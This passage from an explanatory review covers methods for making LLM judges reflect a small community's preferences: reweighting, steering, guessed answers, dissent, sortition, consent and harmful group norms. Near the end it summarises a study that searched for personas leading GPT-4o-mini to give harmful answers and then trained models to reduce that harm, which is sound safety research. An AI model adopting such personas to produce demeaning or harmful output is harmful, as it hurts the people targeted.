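| Prompt with five people's answers, all at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Prompt with five people's answers, one at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Tuned, answer written as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Tuned, with classification layer | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The model with the classification layer did best on all three measures, while the other tuned model did worse than a simple prompt that asked about one claim at a time. With so little data, the form of the output seems to matter as much as whether the model is tuned. But the classification model's lead over the simple prompt is clear only for marginal fidelity, because the 95% ranges for the other two measures overlap. Those ranges also leave out variation between pilot samples and between training runs, since the researchers drew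 one pilot and trained each version once. Even the best individual correlation, 0.37, accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people.

The results were worse for some subgroups. Structural agreement was 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives (range 0 to 0.65). If the pilot had the same political mix as the test group, it included only about 11 conservatives.

A developer can also use the pilot to correct a model's predictions instead of training it. The method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the population's average rating of a claim as follows:

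corrected average = pilot's real average + λ × (model's average for everyone else − model's average for the pilot)

Here λ is larger when the model's predictions for the pilot follow the real answers more closely. For all four prompts, the corrected averages were about 2.1 for the false claims and 3.1 for the true ones, close to the real figures of 2.04 and 3.13. The four results were so similar that most of the information must have come from the 74 people rather than the models. Correction helped the least accurate prompt most and slightly worsened the most accurate one, which had already produced averages of 2.02 and 3.13.

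The correction doesn't work if the model memorised the pilot data during tuning. It then makes no errors on those 74 people, so λ is 1 and the formula returns the model's own average unchanged. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) also points out that using all the human data for fine-tuning leaves none for correcting the results. If a developer split the 74 people evenly between tuning and correction, the 37 left for correction would give a standard error of about 8 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

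Rating claims is fairly close to what a judge does, but the test used the same 36 claims as the training. The result shows that data from 74 people can help predict how others in the population rate those claims. A judge also has to rate new texts, and its accuracy on those may be limited by the number of claims rather than the number of people.

### Reweighting what a judge already notices

A developer with few labels can leave the judge's weights alone and change only how it combines its observations. In *JudgeProfile*, a judge compares two replies on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. A simple statistical model then learns from the target labels how much each attribute should count:

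P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Each d records which reply has more of an attribute, each w is that attribute's learned weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts only 88 numbers, whereas even a small LoRA module has many thousands.

The researchers compared this with LoRA tuning on 17 datasets. The table shows average accuracy on held-back pairs, with the number of labels counted per dataset:

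| Judge | Unadapted | LoRA, 256 labels | Reweighted, 32 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | LoRA, all labels | Reweighted, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8 | 65.7 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 72.9 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7 | 66.4 | 67.2 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 75.7 | 74.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 | 70.2 | 68.5 | 72.0 |

With 256 labels, reweighting worked better than tuning for all four judges, and tuning made two of them worse than before. With all the labels, typically about 2,000 per dataset, tuning worked better for three of the four. This comparison is the most useful one for a small community because it uses models from 2025 and 2026 and gives both methods the same labels. In a separate test of nine judges on three datasets, the gains from reweighting levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

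The targets were dataset labels, though, and few of them represent a recognisable community. The closest is a set of preferences from Reddit, where reweighting with all the labels raised the average accuracy of 21 judges from 58.1% to 66.9%. The method also takes 174 calls per pair instead of one or two, because the judge compares each pair on every attribute in both orders. Using only the six most important attributes cuts this to 12 and keeps most of the gain, but the researchers chose those six with the full set of labels.

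Reweighting can't add a quality that the judge doesn't measure. If a congregation prefers replies that mention faith and none of the 87 attributes captures this, no set of weights will represent the preference. The developer would have to add the attribute, which requires already knowing about the preference.

### Steering with 50 comments

Luo and colleagues change a model's internal activity while it runs. They take 50 questions and run each through the model twice, once with a comment from the target viewpoint in the prompt and once without. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a long list of mostly zero values, encodes both runs. The average difference between them is the steering vector:

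steering vector = average over the 50 questions of (activity with comment − activity without comment)

Adding this vector during later questions is meant to have the same effect as a comment without anyone writing one. On GlobalOpinionQA, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's Jensen-Shannon distance from 0.345 to 0.291 and Gemma-2-9B's from 0.414 to 0.289. Using 150 samples worked no better than using 50. Supplying a comment for every question worked better than the vector, with distances of 0.245 for Llama and 0.239 for Gemma.

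Language models wrote the comments for the country test, following the procedure of Modular Pluralism, so the result doesn't show what 50 comments from real people would achieve. A shorter distance also doesn't always mean a better judge. With three examples in its prompt, Gemma got almost the same distance as with steering, 0.290, but almost never picked the country's most common answer. In a test on hate speech, steering helped Llama but made Gemma worse at finding the hateful texts. Luo and colleagues didn't compare steering with fine-tuning, and they note that training a sparse autoencoder for a model that lacks one would probably take more resources than LoRA.

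### Letting the model fill in the answers

Mahbub and colleagues go further and have a base model guess the group's answers. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts with random answers to a set of questions and changes them one at a time, searching for the combination in which each answer is easiest to predict from the others. The finished answers go into the prompt of an instruction-tuned model as examples of the group's views.

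With Llama-3.1-70B, guessed answers worked as well as real ones. The model predicted a country's most common answer 71.7% of the time with guessed answers and 71.2% with real ones. For US political affiliations, the figures were 81.9% and 81.0%. When the researchers made the guessed answers less consistent but equally accurate, the scores fell by about eight points on both surveys. On the country questions, guessed answers gave smaller models only about half to two-thirds of the benefit of real ones.

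The method can only bring out what the model has already learned about a group, so it should work worst for communities that appear rarely in training data. It brought no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and Brazil's score fell. The researchers therefore supplied the real answer to one question for each of the three lowest-scoring countries, choosing the question where the model's prediction was least certain. They did this once in each of four test runs, which they report as four labels per country. Accuracy was then 70% for Nigeria, 61% for Indonesia and 76% for Britain, compared with 42%, 54% and 61% when the question was chosen at random.

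The paper describes Nigeria's gain as more than thirty points from a baseline of roughly 50%, but that would put the final score above 80%. A relative increase of 33%, from about 53% to 70%, fits the other figures better. Even that is a surprisingly large effect for one answer. The answer may have led the search to a different complete set of guesses. If so, a different random starting point could have just as large an effect, but all these runs used the same one.

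Mahbub and colleagues compared guessed answers with other prompts, not with a tuned model. Their results suggest trying guessed answers before collecting any data if the model's training data covers the group well. A community with little coverage would still need real answers, if only to check the guesses.

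## What happens to dissent within the group, and to safety?

Mahbub and colleagues scored their models on a country's most common answer, which can leave out nearly half the country. Labels that record which of two replies people prefer can also leave out the minority. Suppose six members of a congregation prefer reply A and four prefer reply B. If a developer takes a majority vote and records only "A preferred", the training data will not include the four members' disagreement.

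With the majority label, the Bradley-Terry loss always pushes A's lead up, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the judge gives to A. If the developer keeps all ten labels, the average push is 0.6 − p, which reaches zero when p is 60% and A leads by 0.4 points. If A already leads by 2 points, p is 88%, and the push is 0.12 upward with the majority label but 0.28 downward with all ten. Training directly on the 60/40 split has the same effect as keeping the ten labels.

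Even then, the judge ranks A first. A chatbot trained to earn the highest score will learn to give A every time, so the four dissenters have no influence on it unless the developer also uses the judge's probabilities. A 60/40 split doesn't show whether the same four people lose every vote. If they do, the congregation contains a faction whose preferred answer the judge always ranks second. If the dissenters change from pair to pair, each member is in the majority about 60% of the time. A developer can tell these cases apart only by recording who gave each label.

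Some methods add to the problem. SCPO, for example, gives the least weight to the labels that differ most from a general model's judgments, and some of those labels may come from dissenters. The choice of starting model may matter too. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns that models trained with verifiable rewards, a method suited to problems with one checkable answer, may miss disagreement between annotators.

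### Models tuned on different groups' ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes data on how much people in the same group disagree about a chatbot's replies. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies.

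The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. People in the same group therefore disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would by chance.

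The differences between groups look modest by comparison. Ali and colleagues report that men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would.

They then used DPO to tune separate models on each group's ratings, starting from seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of them versions without the usual safety training. These models write answers and don't judge them. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average difference between the tuned models:

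| Tuned on ratings by | Compared with | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences are statistically significant but small. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness as either 0 or 1, so a difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred scored 1. The study had only 138 Black participants, so the models for that group learned from at most 690 ratings.

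The scores also don't show whether any model suits its own group. Black and conservative participants had rated the original replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants had, yet the models tuned on Black and conservative participants' ratings scored lower. Perhaps these groups find emotional awareness in answers that GPT-4o-mini scores low, or perhaps their more generous ratings gave the models less to learn from. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask each group to rate the new answers.

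Another experiment compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how each changed the toxicity score, compared with no tuning:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater per reply | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. However, the full set also has about three times as many labels as the majority set, and the set with only unanimous ratings probably covers just 15% or so of the replies. Averaging also gives one label per reply, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the weakness may lie in the vote itself. When three raters choose among five options, they often choose three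 different ones, and the rule then picks one at random, which would explain why voting did little better than using one rater.

The experiment is good evidence against throwing ratings away. It doesn't show that the tuned models represent dissenters, because reducing toxicity is a different goal from representing them. The disagreement within groups applies directly to judges, since a reward model would learn from the same ratings. Keeping or averaging all the ratings would probably help judges too, but the study didn't test them.

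### Do group-tuned models flatten people?

Some critics expect any model that speaks for a group to caricature it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) make the most developed case in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, with two arguments about how models learn. First, online text rarely states who wrote it, and an outsider may well have written a text that mentions blind people, so a model told to answer as a blind person will tend to repeat what others think of blind people. Second, training rewards a model for producing likely text, which they argue favours a group's typical answer over the full range of its members' answers.

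The researchers compared answers from four 2023 models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 people with 16 identities. Some people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. On questions about life with impaired vision, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the answers of people with impaired vision in 18 of 24 comparisons. The researchers found no such effect in the tasks closest to a judge's work, such as explaining whether a message is toxic, where identity made little difference to the answers.

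More recent tests of prompted models find that they exaggerate some differences between groups and understate others. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models make groups look too similar, and flatten or reverse differences in attitude, most of all for religion and ethnic origin. These findings may conflict partly because of how researchers measured the differences. According to *Population Fidelity* (2026), a model can seem to shrink or exaggerate group differences depending on whether researchers read its answer probabilities or have it write full answers.

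The usual reply is that a group's measured answers are better evidence than whatever a model picked up from the internet. Wang and colleagues leave room for this, as they make no claim about models trained on data that link each text to its author's identity. The best support comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

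C = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²

Here p₁ is the probability of the first option, p₂ that of the second, and so on. For a congregation that splits 60/40, C is 0.52. A judge that predicts 95/5 has a C of about 0.91, 1.7 times as high, so its answers vary too little.

Skobelev and colleagues tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large surveys. Before tuning, three of the models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After about 3,000 answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. However, training on a small dataset could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to that level, but early training on one survey raised its ratio to 2.2 before it came back down.

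They also proved a limit on the error:

|C(judge) − C(group)| ≤ √KL(group‖judge)

The quantity under the root is the loss that Suh and colleagues used for survey training. As that loss approaches zero, the judge's variety has to approach the group's. For the earlier judge that predicted 40/30/20/10 for a group that splits 50/30/15/5, the limit on the difference in C is 0.18, and the actual difference is 0.065. But C doesn't depend on which option gets which share. A judge that predicts 40/60 for the congregation, which splits 60/40, matches its C of 0.52 even though it has swapped the majority and the minority.

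Other results only partly support the reply. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), tuning raised the average variance of a model's answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 of real respondents, but the full distributions still differed detectably on nearly all 22 questions. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that tuning on about 30 human observations made a model's answers substantially more varied. The fit was still best for White participants, even when the researchers sampled each ethnic group equally.

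Ziaei found that survey tuning can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. His most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, tuned with DPO on World Values Survey answers. It kept half of the real spread of answers overall, 70% to 87% in five Western countries, and only 11% in Nigeria. Sampling its answers more randomly barely helped. DPO trained this model to prefer one answer to another, whereas Skobelev and colleagues trained theirs to reproduce how often people gave each answer. Real data can therefore correct a caricature, but only if there is enough of it and the training method preserves the proportion of people who gave each answer.

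Making a judge accurate addresses only part of the objection. Wang and colleagues also argue that outsiders have long spoken for marginalised people, including disabled people. A judge that matched blind people's ratings exactly could still give a developer a reason to stop asking them.

### Who speaks for the group?

A group's measured opinions depend on which members supply them. Paid online raters are easy to recruit but can be unrepresentative. In the study by Ali and colleagues, only 4% of participants were over 60, and only 19% called themselves conservative or rather conservative. Forum text gives the most weight to the people who post most. A representative survey avoids much of this bias, but usually records answers to a pollster's questions instead of judgments of replies. The choice of source can matter even when overall results look similar. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that pools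 of annotators disagree considerably about individual items, and that small leaderboards hide this.

One remedy is sortition, the lottery with quotas that citizens' assemblies use to choose their members. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied it to 1,394 PRISM raters in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set quotas for seven traits, including age, religion and education, to match the US adult population within 10%. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 people. An algorithm then designed a lottery over the possible panels that gave the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

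The "hard" version draws one panel and trains only on its members' preferences. The "soft" version keeps everyone but weights each rater by their chance of selection:

loss = (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ) / (π₁ + π₂ + … + πₙ)

Here π₁ is the first rater's chance of selection and L₁ is the average loss on that person's comparisons. A rater with a 30% chance counts six times as much as one with a 5% chance. Because each rater's loss is averaged, someone who compared 200 pairs has no more influence than someone who compared 20, if their chances of selection are the same. The same averaging would stop people who post often from dominating a forum's judge.

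The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, so this study also trained an answering model rather than a judge. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, had written and voted on a 75-clause constitution, and GPT-5.2 ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed it. The hard-panel model beat the one trained on all raters 61.8% of the time, and the soft version did so 52.0% of the time.

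The gap between these two figures is a reason for caution. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft version's loss equals the hard version's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw. If representativeness alone produced the gain, the two should have done about equally well. The main experiments used only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The hard-panel model also trained for as many steps as the others on a tenth of the data, but it still came first when the researchers shortened its training. Even the soft version's small lead may come partly from counting each rater once, which the comparison model didn't do.

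Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States. The quotas cover one trait at a time, so a panel can have the right number of women and of Black people but hardly any Black women. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Sortition also doesn't solve the opening problem, because even a perfectly representative panel can split 60/40, and a single ranking will then put the majority's choice first.

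### Consent and control over the data

Ali and colleagues told their participants that the ratings would help train future models. People whose posts and votes become training data are seldom told. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that developers often include people's internet data without their consent or even knowledge.

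Better representation can also require more sensitive data. Religion and ethnic origin, where *Necessary for What?* finds that models distort attitudes most, are both special categories of personal data. In a small community, a few demographic details may also be enough to identify a member.

Individual consent may not be enough when a developer claims that a judge represents a whole community, because a member who agrees to share her own ratings can't authorise the developer to speak for everyone else. Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that Indigenous peoples have a collective right to govern data about their members, lands and cultures. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance in 2019. These are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. On this view, a people could set conditions on a judge trained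 on its data, keep sacred or restricted knowledge out of it, or refuse to have one.

If a community refuses to take part, a general-purpose judge will still score answers about it, using what outsiders have written. And a council that grants or refuses permission may not speak for all of the community's members. These are reasons to let a community choose how it makes the decision, but they don't give a developer the right to make it instead. Giving the community its own LoRA module can help, because the community can delete the module. It would be much harder to remove one group's influence from a model trained on many groups together.

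### When the group's preference is harmful

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Kenyans averaged 3.44. Ziaei's most accurate model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in 11 countries. That is a poor prediction of Kenyan opinion, but most developers would want a chatbot to give that answer. If a judge that accurately reflected Kenyan opinion were used as a reward, it could favour replies that excuse violence. This would go against the interests of the many Kenyans who reject such violence and the women who suffer it, so limiting how far the reward follows the group's preferences can also protect people within the group.

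Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026), in *When Personas Become Harmful*, studied where such a limit might lie. They had GPT-4.1 write personas with strong values on controversial topics, then revise both the personas and the topics until GPT-4o-mini gave a harmful answer. This worked more than 47% of the time. Because they were deliberately searching for harmful cases, the figure doesn't estimate how often a real community's values would lead to harmful answers.

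They then trained five open models on revised, less harmful answers. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's harm score on a 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.57 to 0.18, but its faithfulness to the persona also fell, from 0.79 to 0.56. But ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.42 to 0.27 and left its faithfulness almost unchanged.

Shen and colleagues set this limit using principles of global citizenship endorsed by UNESCO, such as human rights and respect for diversity. Under these principles, a model speaking for a religious conservative may oppose same-sex marriage but may not demean gay people. They also trained a model with separate settings for safety and faithfulness to the persona, both controlled by the user. They argue that even at the lowest safety setting, this model is no more harmful than the original model with the same persona. If a judge had such settings, whoever ran it would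 decide how much to protect everyone else.

Developers would still need to test for safety after filtering out hateful data. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) reports that training a model even on positive or neutral values can make it less safe. A developer could also keep prediction and reward apart by leaving the judge's estimates of group opinion unaltered but letting it rank only replies that pass a separate safety check.

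Someone still has to write the rules for that check. Ziems and colleagues note that the people with power over annotators, such as project managers and clients, often choose which values to prioritise. The 75-clause constitution is more democratic, but the panel of Americans behind it has no obvious authority over a Kenyan community. The community could write its own rules on most matters, though its majority shouldn't be the minority's only safeguard against harm. International principles have wider support, but they are too general to settle individual cases. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini decided whether an answer had violated them.
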